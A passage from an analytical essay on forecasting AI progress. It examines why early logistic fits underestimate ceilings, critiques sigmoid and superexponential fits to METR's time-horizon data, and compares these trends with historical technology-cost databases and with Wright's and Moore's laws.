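The method that suits the noise gives more consistent estimates of the ceiling, but they are usually too low, with three-quarters below 55% of the true value. Fitting raw values gives a better median but far more scatter, with a quarter of the estimates more than 20 times too high. With both methods, the bias lasts until the data cover 30–40% of the curve. It also appeared with other kinds of noise and with the Gompertz curve, where it faded earlier. Doubling the number of early observations reduced the scatter but did not solve the problem.

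Underestimating the ceiling also makes the predicted slowdown too early. By the approximation above, an estimate of 0.4K shifts the inflection point by ln 0.4 / r, which is three years too early at Wagenvoort's growth rate of 0.3 per year. The true inflection point was ten years after the last observation, and the typical fit put it seven years after. The forecast followed the true curve only up to about 20% of its ceiling.

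The sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's raw time horizons has its inflection point in the past. A biased fit would also produce a recent inflection point if growth had not slowed at all. The simulations do not show that this curve is wrong, however, because they cover series that had not yet reached half their ceiling.

### Correcting the bias

The bias follows a regular pattern, so Wagenvoort tries to measure and remove it using a parametric bootstrap, which generates artificial data from a fitted curve to test how the fitting method behaves. This relies on the fact that early data determine the growth rate and the amount of noise fairly well, even when the ceiling is far off.

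The analyst first fits a logistic curve to the real series. The analyst then generates many artificial series with the same estimated growth rate and noise but a known ceiling, and cuts them off at different stages. The analyst fits a logistic curve to each one and records the ratio of the fitted ceiling to the true one, and the time between the last observation and the fitted inflection point. Comparing this time in the real fit with the times in the artificial fits shows which stage the real series has probably reached. The analyst then divides the real fit's ceiling by the average ratio for that stage. If the real fit gives a ceiling of 400, and artificial fits at the matching stage average 0.4 of their true ceilings, the corrected ceiling is 1,000.

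In simulations that stopped at 5% of the curve, the correction raised the median estimate from 0.4 times the true ceiling to almost exactly the true value. However, a quarter of the corrected estimates were still below 0.6 times the true ceiling, and another quarter were above 1.25 times.

This success depends on the artificial series resembling the real one. Wagenvoort's correction needs noise that scales with the curve, and it works less well as the noise grows. With twice the noise, the median corrected estimate for data ending at 1–5% of the curve was 30–80% of the true ceiling. Wagenvoort also applied the method to solar power, whose noise was about five times the main simulation's level, and to electric vehicles, which had only 15 annual observations. The thesis presents both as illustrations, not firm forecasts. The correction also can't help if the process isn't logistic, because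 the artificial series then have the wrong shape.

A later chapter of the thesis uses the histories of 120 mature technologies to forecast from 5% of the curve, typically to within a factor of two. The added information about the ceiling comes from those technologies, so the result depends on whether the new technology resembles them.

### Modis's defence of S-curve forecasting

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis has argued for decades that logistic curves can predict the future if people use them with care. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), Modis estimates having made between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic fits. Modis trusts them because of the process behind the curve, which the review *Forecasting* (2020) presents as a natural law of growth in competition. A logistic is appropriate when something can multiply and competes for a limited resource, such as a species in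 a habitat or a product in a market. Modis reasons that such a niche always fills up under natural circumstances, so a partly complete process will continue to completion.

Modis argues that the curve already includes the effect of competitors launching better products if they launched several during the period covered by the data. Only an event unlike anything in that period, such as a nuclear war, would be a good reason to doubt the forecast.

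Modis also accepts much of the statistical criticism, writing in the 2007 article that all fitting programs are biased towards a low ceiling and that noise makes this worse. To compensate, Modis fits the data several times with different weights, usually heavier on recent points, and keeps the highest reasonable ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues list this method among their remedies. Even with this method, Modis's forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, though within the stated margin of error.

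In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) fitted some 35,000 simulated curves to calculate margins of error for the ceiling. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the ceiling will be accurate to within 20%, with 90% confidence. Modis's 2007 article gives the same margin with 95% confidence. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (Modis, 2024) applies the tables from the 1994 study to three energy series with data up to 2018.

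| Series | Share of curve covered | Error in ceiling | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US oil from fracking | 30% | ±30% | 95% |
| World energy consumption | 70% | ±14% | 90% |
| US oil from older methods | 85% | ±2.8% | 95% |

These margins look much better than the results of Cook and Wagenvoort, and for the last two series they may be reasonable if the process really is logistic. The margin for fracking is harder to accept because looking it up requires knowing what share of the curve the data cover, which depends on the estimated ceiling. In Wagenvoort's simulation, a typical series that had reached 5% of its true ceiling would appear to have reached 12.5%, and a quarter of the series would appear to have reached 25% or more. An analyst whose fitted ceiling is too low will overestimate the share covered and look up a margin that is too narrow.

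The oil data also show that a good fit can fail late in the curve. American production followed Modis's curve closely until about 2008, when the curve was roughly 80% complete. Fracking then caused a sharp rise. Modis calls fracking a "mutation" and gives it its own logistic, which leaves the curve for older methods intact. But a forecast of the country's total production from the original curve would have been far too low. AI raises the same difficulty, because Modis's theory requires a clear definition of what is growing, and it's unclear whether that should be a model family, a training method or the whole field.

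Modis's most recent logistic fit, in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), uses 14 milestones in human history, from the domestication of fire to the emergence of AI in 2023. Modis assumes that all were equally important, and so takes the complexity each one added to be inversely proportional to the time until the next. A bell-shaped curve, which represents a logistic's growth per step, fits these values closely (R² = 0.985). The curve peaks about now and places the next comparable milestone around 2050.

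The close fit is weak evidence for the peak. Modis notes that all the milestones before the Renaissance follow a purely exponential trend, so the evidence of slowing comes from the few after it. The fitted peak lies less than one milestone beyond the last data point, which is where the bias described above would tend to put it. An earlier version of the analysis, from 2002, already put complexity close to its maximum and the next milestone around 2033, but by Modis's own dating that milestone arrived ten years early.

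### When an early fit can be trusted

An early logistic fit is much more reliable when the ceiling comes from independent information, such as the size of a population. The straight-line regression described earlier then only has to estimate the growth rate r and the inflection date. If a quantity has reached 5% of a known ceiling and r is 0.3 per year, the inflection point is ln 19 / 0.3 = 9.8 years away. A 10% error in r moves that date by about a year.

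The outside limit must also be close to the real ceiling to help much. A disease can't infect more people than the population contains, but it may infect far fewer. In a simple model where everyone mixes at random, new infections start to decline once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population has had the disease, where R₀ is the number of people each case infects at first. That share is half for an R₀ of 2 and two-thirds for an R₀ of 3, and R₀ is uncertain early in an epidemic. In the worked example, if we know that the ceiling is at most a million, we can conclude only that the inflection point will come before period 20.

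One COVID-19 study proposed that forecasts become reliable once a quantity has passed a third of its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the study's own ceiling estimates were far too low, so the researchers could not have known when the quantity had reached that point. Sandberg's group would trust such a rule only if the ceiling came from independent evidence.

Without an outside ceiling, the most useful evidence is a clear fall in the percentage growth rate. Rearranging the earlier formula for that rate, g = r(1 − y/K), gives

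K = y / (1 − g/r)

The next table applies this formula and assumes that the analyst knows the ratio g/r to within 0.1 either way.

| Current growth rate, as a share of r | Estimated ceiling | Range of ceilings |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 times the current level | 6.7 times to no ceiling |
| 90% | 10 times | 5 times to no ceiling |
| 80% | 5 times | 3.3 to 10 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.7 to 2.5 times |
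| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.1 to 1.4 times |

The estimate of the ceiling has no upper limit until the growth rate has fallen by more than the error in measuring it. The range then narrows quickly, to less than a factor of two by the inflection point. The estimate can still be too low if the curve isn't symmetric. According to *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022), most adoption curves keep rising for longer after the inflection point than a logistic would.

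A single slowdown, like that of the largest training runs around 2018, is not enough to locate a ceiling, because the proportional growth rate on a logistic curve keeps falling as the level rises. METR's time horizons have not reached even the first row of the table, since their doubling times have shortened since 2024. The series therefore has no falling growth rate from which to estimate the ceiling K by fitting a single logistic curve to all of it.

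### A checklist for a fitted ceiling

An analyst can run the following checks on any series of this kind, and a reader can ask whether a published forecast includes them.

1. Look for a falling growth rate before fitting a logistic. Plot the percentage growth rate against the level of the quantity, averaging over several points if the data are noisy. On a logistic curve this plot is a straight line that slopes down and reaches zero at K. If the line is flat or rises, the series contains no evidence of a ceiling.

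2. Profile the fit over a range of ceilings. Fix K at one value, find the best r and starting level for it, and record the sum of the squared errors, each divided by the variance of the noise. Then repeat for other ceilings, including some that are absurdly high. A 95% interval contains roughly those ceilings whose sum is within 3.84 of the lowest. Take six measurements that happen to lie exactly on the K = 100 curve from period 0 to period 5, with an assumed error of 10%. A ceiling of 50 then raises the sum by only 1.0, a ceiling of 1,000 by 0.7, and no ceiling at all by 0.8, so the data can't exclude any of them.

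3. Drop the last point and refit, then drop the last two. In the earlier example of an exponential whose final measurement was 10% too low, removing that point raises the ceiling from about 160 to infinity. Refitting as if at earlier dates is a useful extension. If the inflection point was always just ahead of the latest data, its current position is probably an artefact too.

4. Report an interval for K, and leave its upper end open if the profile stays flat. Sandberg and colleagues advise treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound. They make an exception for processes that start to slow almost as soon as they begin to grow, where the estimate is more likely to be an upper bound. The interval should also include results from at least one asymmetric curve, such as the Gompertz, because an interval calculated from the logistic alone assumes that the logistic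 is correct.

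## Comparing rival curves on the time-horizon data

The best-known claim that METR's time horizons are approaching a ceiling comes from Ge and colleagues, who posted their preprint in February 2026. They used results from METR's original 170 tasks and kept the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They took METR's horizon for each model as given and fitted the curve

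h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here h is the horizon in minutes, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling, previously written K. The other two parameters set the steepness and the date of the inflection point. A program adjusted all three parameters to minimise the mean squared error, with errors measured in minutes. The best-fitting curve had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, five months before the last model in the data. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

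The inflection date also gives the ceiling, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling on that date. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's estimates of 92 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. Interpolating between them gives about 103 minutes on the inflection date, 6 June, so the ceiling is about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours. A sigmoid with this ceiling and inflection date that also passes through METR's 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has an error very close to the published 27, so it should be nearly the same as the published curve.

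Ge and colleagues concede that comparing curves fitted in different ways "is not fair", and they say they are not offering a rigorous forecast. They also measured every error on the same data they had used for fitting. In their abstract, however, they state less cautiously that the data do not support exponential growth even over shorter periods. They also made the title firmer. The preprint's title is a question about whether AI capabilities are increasing exponentially, while the later version, for the machine-learning conference ICML, is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

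### Why the error comparison misleads

Ge and colleagues compared the two curves by their errors in minutes, the same measure they had used to fit their sigmoid. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the time horizons, so the comparison favored the sigmoid regardless of its shape.

Errors in minutes also depend almost entirely on the newest models. If METR's curve had passed exactly through 14 of the 15 models and missed the newest by 71 minutes, its mean squared error would still have been 340. The table shows how well two curves fit four of the models, with all horizons in minutes. The first is the sigmoid reconstructed above. The second is an exponential that starts at GPT-4's horizon (4 minutes, according to Nguyen and Fithian) and doubles every 196 days, METR's long-run rate.

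| Model | METR's horizon | Sigmoid | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 | 0.35 | 4 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 92 | 83 | 60 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 137 | 128 | 89 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 162 | 162 | 128 |
| Sum of squared errors in minutes | | 175 | 4,484 |
| Sum of squared errors in natural logarithms | | 5.9 | 0.42 |

The sigmoid is better by a factor of 26 on the first score and worse by a factor of 14 on the second. It gives GPT-4 a horizon of 21 seconds, which is too short by a factor of 11, but this adds only 13 to its score in minutes, as much as an error of less than 4 minutes on GPT-5 would add. For GPT-2, the sigmoid implies a horizon of about 0.0002 seconds.

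Curves are better fitted to the logarithms of the horizons, because the measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizons. METR's estimate of a model's horizon is typically uncertain by a factor of two or more, whether the horizon is four minutes or four hours.

Scoring both curves in minutes is fair if both are also fitted in minutes. Refitting an exponential this way to METR's published horizons for the 15 models gives a doubling time of around 175 days and a mean squared error of about 90. The fitting method therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between the exponential's original error of 340 and the sigmoid's 27. The sigmoid still fits better, though it has three parameters and the exponential has two.

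That remaining advantage reflects a slow stretch at the end of the data. From o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the horizon rose by 76% in seven months, a doubling time of 266 days. Ge and colleagues were right that recent progress looked more like a straight line in minutes than an exponential, but the stretch was short and contained only four record-setting models.

### The ceiling and the models that passed it

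Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Cotra put its horizon at about five hours, well above the sigmoid's ceiling. METR added it to the public chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date. Adding this model to the data without refitting the curve would raise the sigmoid's mean squared error from 27 to about 1,200.

| Model | METR's 50% horizon | Multiple of the sigmoid's ceiling |
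|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 3.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 4.7 |
| Leading models, November 2026 | about 40 hours | 12 |

The forecast ceiling is too low even allowing for measurement uncertainty. The lower bounds of the 95% intervals were 5.3 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.5 hours for Mythos Preview. The newer task suites account for some of the increase, but changing the tasks alone lengthened GPT-5's horizon by 55%, far less than a factor of 12. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander ranks the forecast first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", ahead of repeated predictions that solar power was about to level off.

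METR's long-run exponential was also too low. Doubling every 196 days from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes gives just under 10 hours for late November 2026, about a quarter of the week-long horizon in the update by Kinniment and colleagues. The results refute the single sigmoid without confirming the seven-month trend it was meant to replace.

### Base ability multiplied by reasoning ability

Ge and colleagues' second model is more interesting than their sigmoid because it gives a reason for growth to slow. They argue that ordinary language models improved quickly as developers added data and parameters, then began to level off, and that training models to reason kept overall progress going. They write the horizon as a product:

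h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

Base ability, b, and reasoning ability, r, each follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. For a model that doesn't reason, r is zero and the bracket equals 1. Multiplication fits the idea that reasoning needs a capable base model and makes that model more useful.

They fitted this formula to the passes and failures on METR's tasks and found inflection points on 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

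They also tried replacing the two logistic curves with exponentials or splines. The mean squared errors in minutes were 204 for the logistic version, 512 for the splines and 2,875 for the exponentials, which they read as support for the logistic version. But this ranking is weak evidence about the shape of growth, because the program fitted the curves by maximising the likelihood of the task results, not by minimising errors in minutes. The exponential version has more than eight times the error of METR's single exponential, even though it includes that curve as a special case, with γ₂ close to zero. If the program had minimised errors in minutes, the exponential version would have done at least as well as METR's curve.

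#### What the theorem proves

To show that staggered technologies can look exponential together, Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified product of k logistic curves:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here σ is the logistic function with a ceiling of 1, x is time, and the inflection points are α apart, with α at least 2. Long before its inflection point, each curve is close to an exponential, e^(x − iα) for the i-th curve. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so at first the product grows like e^(kx). The theorem shows that this holds to within a factor of 5 until time 0. After the last inflection point, the product lies between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. In between, it is roughly

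f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

Ge and colleagues describe this middle period as exponential progress with a shrinking base. The product's percentage growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of its logistic curves. Each curve contributes nearly its full rate of 1 while it is far below its ceiling, half that at its inflection point, and almost nothing as it nears the ceiling. The table shows three curves with inflection points at times 4, 8 and 12.

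| Time | Growth rate of the product |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.98 |
| 4 | 2.48 |
| 8 | 1.50 |
| 12 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.02 |

The product keeps rising until the last curve levels off, but its growth rate halves between times 0 and 8, so it bends downwards throughout on a logarithmic chart. Over a short period, noise could hide the bend and make the product look exponential. But the percentage growth rate of such a product cannot rise, because every component's growth rate only falls.

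The formula that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data avoids this restriction because of the 1 inside its bracket. Reasoning multiplies the horizon by a factor that starts at 1, where it has no effect, and later rises to as much as 1 + γ₂. The boost to percentage growth rises, peaks when this factor reaches the square root of its final value, and then falls. If reasoning eventually lengthens horizons 20-fold, for example, the boost peaks when it has lengthened them about 4.5-fold. A new technology that has no effect at first can therefore cause an acceleration like the one METR measured and still level off later.

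#### How the two-part forecast has fared

METR's seven-month trend, extended from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, reaches about six hours by 3 July 2026, so the two-part forecast should be near six hours then. By that date, both of its components are past their inflection points and each has less than one doubling left, so the forecast's ceiling must be below about 24 hours. METR's estimate of about 40 hours in November exceeds that ceiling, and Opus 4.6 was already well ahead of the forecast early in the year.

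This counts against the fitted dates and sizes, but a third component could have begun to contribute in 2026. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their forecast depends on whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning arrives, which only knowledge of the field can answer. They add that METR's exponential makes the opposite assumption, that new breakthroughs will keep coming. This describes both forecasts fairly, but it makes the multiplicative model hard to test, because an analyst who may add a component after every failed forecast can fit any rising series. To be testable, the model needs a stated number of components and a measure of each one's progress that doesn't come from the horizons.

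The choice of components also affects what a slowdown would look like. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to better algorithms and the rest to growth in compute. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the doubling time would lengthen from 131 days to 285. The line on a logarithmic chart would become less steep but keep rising without a ceiling.

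### METR's objections and the evidence of acceleration

METR's original paper compared an exponential with a straight line in minutes and a hyperbola, using models released up to March 2025. The exponential fit much better than the other two. The paper also found that a sigmoid's inflection point lay far in the future, but Ge and colleagues complain that it discussed a sigmoid only informally, in an appendix, without figures that would let readers rule one out.

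METR now objects to the logistic both because the data show no slowdown and because, with data from only the left side of the curve, small changes in the measurements can produce "wildly different asymptotes". The second objection is a good reason not to trust a fitted ceiling, but it does not show that no ceiling exists. METR also calls the logistic a poor fit, which is true only if the ceiling is low. A logistic with a very high ceiling fits almost as well as an exponential.

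The exponential's close fit is also weaker evidence than it looks. Ge and colleagues report that METR's straight line through the logarithms of the time horizons has an R² of 0.98. A straight line would have the same R² on the logarithms of evenly spaced, noise-free data in which the percentage growth rate rose steadily to three times its initial value, or fell steadily to a third of it. A high R² shows that horizons have risen a great deal and fairly smoothly, but it gives little indication of whether growth is speeding up or slowing down.

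Shortening doubling times are better evidence, because a logistic curve's doubling times can only lengthen. On the reconstructed sigmoid, the doubling time is 88 days in the early years, 177 days at the inflection point in June 2025 and over 400 days by November 2025. But the doubling times estimated by ryan_greenblatt shorten to 135 days in the first part of 2025, and a single logistic cannot fit that trend with any ceiling.

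METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) offers a little more support for a steepening trend. When METR joined its new estimates to the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the overall doubling time was still 196 days, but a straight line fit slightly less well than before. A steepening trend would worsen the fit, but so would extra scatter from combining two sets of tasks.

Acceleration rules out a single logistic for the whole period since 2019. A logistic that began with reasoning models in 2024 is still possible, because it would have only about two years of data and could be in its early phase. Anyone proposing such a curve would need to show that the growth rate fell within those two years. It seemed to be falling from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, until Opus 4.5 came out.

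A rule about which data to include could also create a false slowdown. METR regards horizons above 16 hours as unreliable on its earlier tasks, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows METR's fitting rule by omitting any model above that limit. If several models have true horizons near 16 hours, the rule tends to keep underestimates and discard overestimates, which flattens the right-hand end of the fitted line. Omitting every model released after a certain date would avoid this bias, because a release date doesn't depend on the measured horizon.

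### Four curves that fit almost equally well

A Bayesian reanalysis from 2026, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, compares several shapes of growth within one statistical model, which removes the mismatch in Ge and colleagues' comparison. It uses an item-response model in which every task has its own difficulty. Difficulty rises on average with the logarithm of human time, but two tasks of the same length can differ. The analysis then makes the ability of AI models follow one of four curves over time:

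- a straight line, which implies exponential growth in horizons
- a quadratic, which steepens and so implies superexponential growth
- a power law, which can bend either way
- a saturating S-curve, which puts a ceiling on ability

The analysis scores each curve by estimating how well it would predict observations left out of the fit, summing the logarithms of the predicted probabilities. The four scores differ by at most about 6 points. Even that difference may exaggerate the evidence for one curve over another, because repeated attempts by one model at the same task aren't independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a task all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that METR's type of model would imply if attempts were independent.

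The next table gives the average date at which each curve reaches a 50% horizon of one month or 125 years, with 95% intervals.

| Ability over time | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
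| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The month here appears to be a calendar month of about 720 hours. The straight line has a doubling time of 4.3 months, so it would reach a working month of 167 hours about nine months sooner. If the month is 720 hours, the line passes through roughly 20 hours in November 2026, which is half of METR's later estimate. This gap slightly favours the steeper curves, but a change of tasks can introduce an error at least that large. METR's estimate also doesn't exclude the saturating curve, whose ceiling could lie anywhere between the week-long tasks of late 2026 and a month.

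METR staff replied that the first version of the analysis had left out models from before the current task suite, and that they expected data going back to 2019 to favour the straight line or a slightly steepening power law. When the author added those models, the scores moved even closer together, to within about 3 points. The older data also showed a bend that no single smooth curve fitted well. A line with a break was the natural candidate, but the analysis did not test one.

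Its intervals are also too narrow, because it treats the human time for each task as exactly known. At 80% success, the definition of a horizon matters more than the shape of the curve. With a straight line, the horizon reaches one month in February 2029 if the model needs an 80% chance of passing a one-month task of average difficulty, but in October 2030 if it has to pass 80% of randomly chosen one-month tasks. Under the first definition, switching from a straight line to a quadratic moves the date by only a year.

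Given this result, a forecaster's prior beliefs determine whether they predict that the time horizon will reach one month in 2027 or never. The result also weakens the case for reporting any one of the four curves alone, including the exponential.

### Hyperbolic and superexponential fits

If the horizon grew at a rate proportional to its square, so that dh/dt = kh², it would follow a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date. Some people expect this because more capable AI could speed up the research that produces its successors. That is a reason to try the curve, but the date still has to be estimated from the data, like a logistic's ceiling.

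The Bayesian reanalysis also fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It set a prior for that date and updated it with METR's results, but the estimate hardly moved. The results constrained the date as poorly as early data constrain the ceiling of a logistic curve.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compared an exponential and a hyperbola using the Akaike information criterion, which, like the BIC, penalises extra parameters. It converted the scores into weights that add up to 1. On METR's 50% horizons, the exponential had a weight of 0.55 and the hyperbola 0.45, which is close to a tie.

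The hyperbola did far better, with a weight of 0.99, on a new measure that compares AI with the people who attempted METR's tasks. People also fail more often as tasks get longer. The new measure is the task length at which a model's success rate drops below theirs. For GPT-5 it was about 4.5 hours, twice the model's 50% horizon. Write the logarithm of the odds of success as a − β ln t for both AI and people. The two are equal when

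ln t = (a_AI − a_human) / (β_AI − β_human)

In METR's data, AI models beat humans on short tasks, but their success rate falls more steeply as tasks get longer. If the AI slope approaches the human one, the task length at which the two success curves cross goes to infinity. A finite date for this makes sense, since it only means that AI beats the human participants at every length. A 50% horizon becomes infinite only if longer tasks stop being harder for the model at all.

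The fitted hyperbola put that date at 2 September 2026. The date moved to April 2027 under the assumption that people could pass 80% of 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% implied by METR's data, while extending the trend in the slopes alone gave about 2029. The analysis left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and by its own account its weights depend heavily on such choices. METR's human participants also had weak incentives to finish long tasks, and on their fitted curve, people would pass only about 3% of month-long tasks. According to an addendum, Opus 4.5 had already roughly matched the human slope, so the measure may have reached infinity because the human comparison was too easy.

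Epoch AI's out-of-sample test compared eight curves, none of which had a ceiling. The test can help judge whether progress has sped up, but it isn't evidence against a plateau.

#### The AI 2027 curve

The *AI 2027* scenario used a superexponential curve for 80% horizons. In a simple version of such a curve, the first doubling takes 110 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to 110 / 0.1 = 1,100 days, so the curve reaches infinity in three years. After one year it is only 1.4 times as high as an exponential with a constant 110-day doubling time, a difference that would be hard to detect in METR's data. After two years it is 13 times as high, a large enough difference to show in the data if the forecast is wrong.

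A reply to tdo pointed out that the *AI 2027* line would reach an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes in August of that year, and METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was 42 minutes, less than a fifth of the forecast.

Naam reports a much larger failure in late 2026, when the scenario's 80% horizons are 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's. Most of that gap comes from comparing benchmark tasks with real work. The horizons that Naam infers from the ECI for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long as the internal figures, and the scenario's horizons are only about three times as long as those ECI-based estimates. The factor of three is the relevant one for criticizing the curve's shape, but someone forecasting the automation of real research has good reason to worry about the larger gap.

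*AI 2027* has done better on the speed of AI research. Mowshowitz judges that the acceleration METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Faster research is the mechanism that would make horizons grow superexponentially, so that mechanism may be at work even though the scenario's horizon curve rose too early. Estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic vary so widely that they fit both growth that keeps accelerating and growth that settles at a higher constant rate.

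## Comparing AI trends with technology databases

Several curves fit METR's data almost equally well, so a forecast depends heavily on the forecaster's prior beliefs about how technologies improve. Historical records can inform those beliefs. Researchers have compiled yearly figures for dozens of technologies, from beer to transistors, and used them to test how well simple extrapolation would have worked.

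### What the databases record

The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database records the yearly cost of one unit of a technology, such as a transistor or a watt of solar capacity. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used it to study 62 technologies in chemicals, computer hardware, energy and other fields. Each series had to keep the same unit throughout and have at least ten consecutive years of cost and production data. The longest covered 39 years.

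*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses data on 66 technologies, mostly from the same database. Our World in Data charts these data publicly in *The cost of 66 different technologies over time*. In 61 of the 66 series, costs fell by at most about 11% a year, and in some they did not fall at all. Costs fell faster in the other five, which are transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing.

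The sample is skewed towards chemicals, which make up 43 of the 66 technologies. The chemical data come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they can't show whether costs levelled off after that.

Christopher Magee of MIT and various co-authors have also collected performance measures. According to Farmer and Lafond, Koh and Magee examined many products unrelated to computing and proposed that exponential improvement is a general pattern, though usually much slower than in computers. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) lists yearly improvement rates that Benson and Magee calculated for 28 fields. Singh and colleagues later covered nearly all definable technologies by estimating each one's rate from its patents. Those estimates are useful for comparing how fast technologies improve, but a single rate can't show whether a technology improved steadily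 or in jumps.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later ran the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was growing exponentially. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost = A e^(−at)

A is the starting cost, t is time and a is the rate of decline. Theodore Wright had proposed a different relation in 1936, after studying the cost of building aeroplanes. In Wright's law, cost depends on x, the total number of units ever produced:

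cost = B x^(−w)

Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by the same percentage. The usual explanation is that people learn by making things. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright studied only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design, whereas later researchers have applied the law to whole fields in which designs change.

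A buyer can wait for prices to fall if Moore's law is right. But if Wright's law is right, prices fall only because people keep buying, and a government could speed up the decline by ordering more.

Nagy and colleagues tested both laws and four other formulas by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from many past dates and comparing them with later data. Wright's law was the most accurate, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted the old data well but made large, erratic errors on new data, so the researchers dropped it. Accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the remaining formulas.

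The economist Devendra Sahal had already explained why the two laws are hard to tell apart. Suppose total production also grows exponentially, as x = C e^(gt). Solving for time gives t = ln(x/C) / g. Putting this into Moore's law gives

cost = A (x/C)^(−a/g)

This is Wright's law with w = a/g. If cost falls at a rate of 0.10 per year and total production grows at 0.30, then w is one-third, and each doubling of production lowers the cost by 1 − 2^(−1/3), or 21%. Both laws fit the same data perfectly, and their predictions differ only when production growth changes. If growth slowed to 0.15 per year, Wright's law would predict that cost falls at 0.05 per year, while Moore's law would still predict 0.10.

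Total production did grow roughly exponentially in almost every series that Nagy and colleagues studied, so their data gave little basis for telling the laws apart. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later tested the laws again and found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. When one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off by a similar amount in the same direction.

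AI data have the same weakness. METR plots time horizons against release dates, as Moore's law would suggest, but training compute has also grown exponentially since 2020, so a plot against compute would look similar. A good fit to release dates is therefore no evidence that progress would continue at the same pace if developers increased compute more slowly.

### Farmer and Lafond's error formula

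Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how wrong an extrapolation is likely to be. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation σ. The shocks accumulate, so a year when costs fall unusually fast permanently lowers their expected path. In the log-linear regression described earlier, such a year is a temporary departure from a fixed line.

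The two methods give different forecasts when the latest point is off the trend. Claude Fable 5.2's ECI score of 174 was about 6 points above Epoch AI's line, which rises by 14 points a year. Extending the line gives a record of about 182 a year later, while a random walk adds the same 14 points to the latest score and gives about 188.

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond add τ times the estimated drift to the latest value. They estimate the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes, which equals the last value minus the first, divided by m, because the values in between cancel out.

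Two things can go wrong with such a forecast. New shocks will arrive, and τ independent shocks have a combined variance of σ²τ. The estimated drift will also be a little off, with a variance of σ²/m. That error repeats every year, so over τ years it contributes τ² times as much. Adding the two gives

error variance ≈ σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The second term is larger than the first when τ exceeds m, and most of the uncertainty then comes from not knowing the underlying growth rate.

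The table gives margins of error for an example series as long as the AI record, with six yearly changes from 2020 to 2026 and an estimated σ of 0.5. If the series grows 5× a year on average, growth will be between 3× and 8× in about two-thirds of years. The margins use Student's t distribution, which is wider than the normal bell curve, because σ is estimated from only six changes.

| Years ahead | Share of error variance from the drift estimate | Half of outcomes within a factor of | 95% of outcomes within a factor of |
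|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 1.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 33% | 2.2 | 15 |
| 6 | 50% | 3.5 | 86 |

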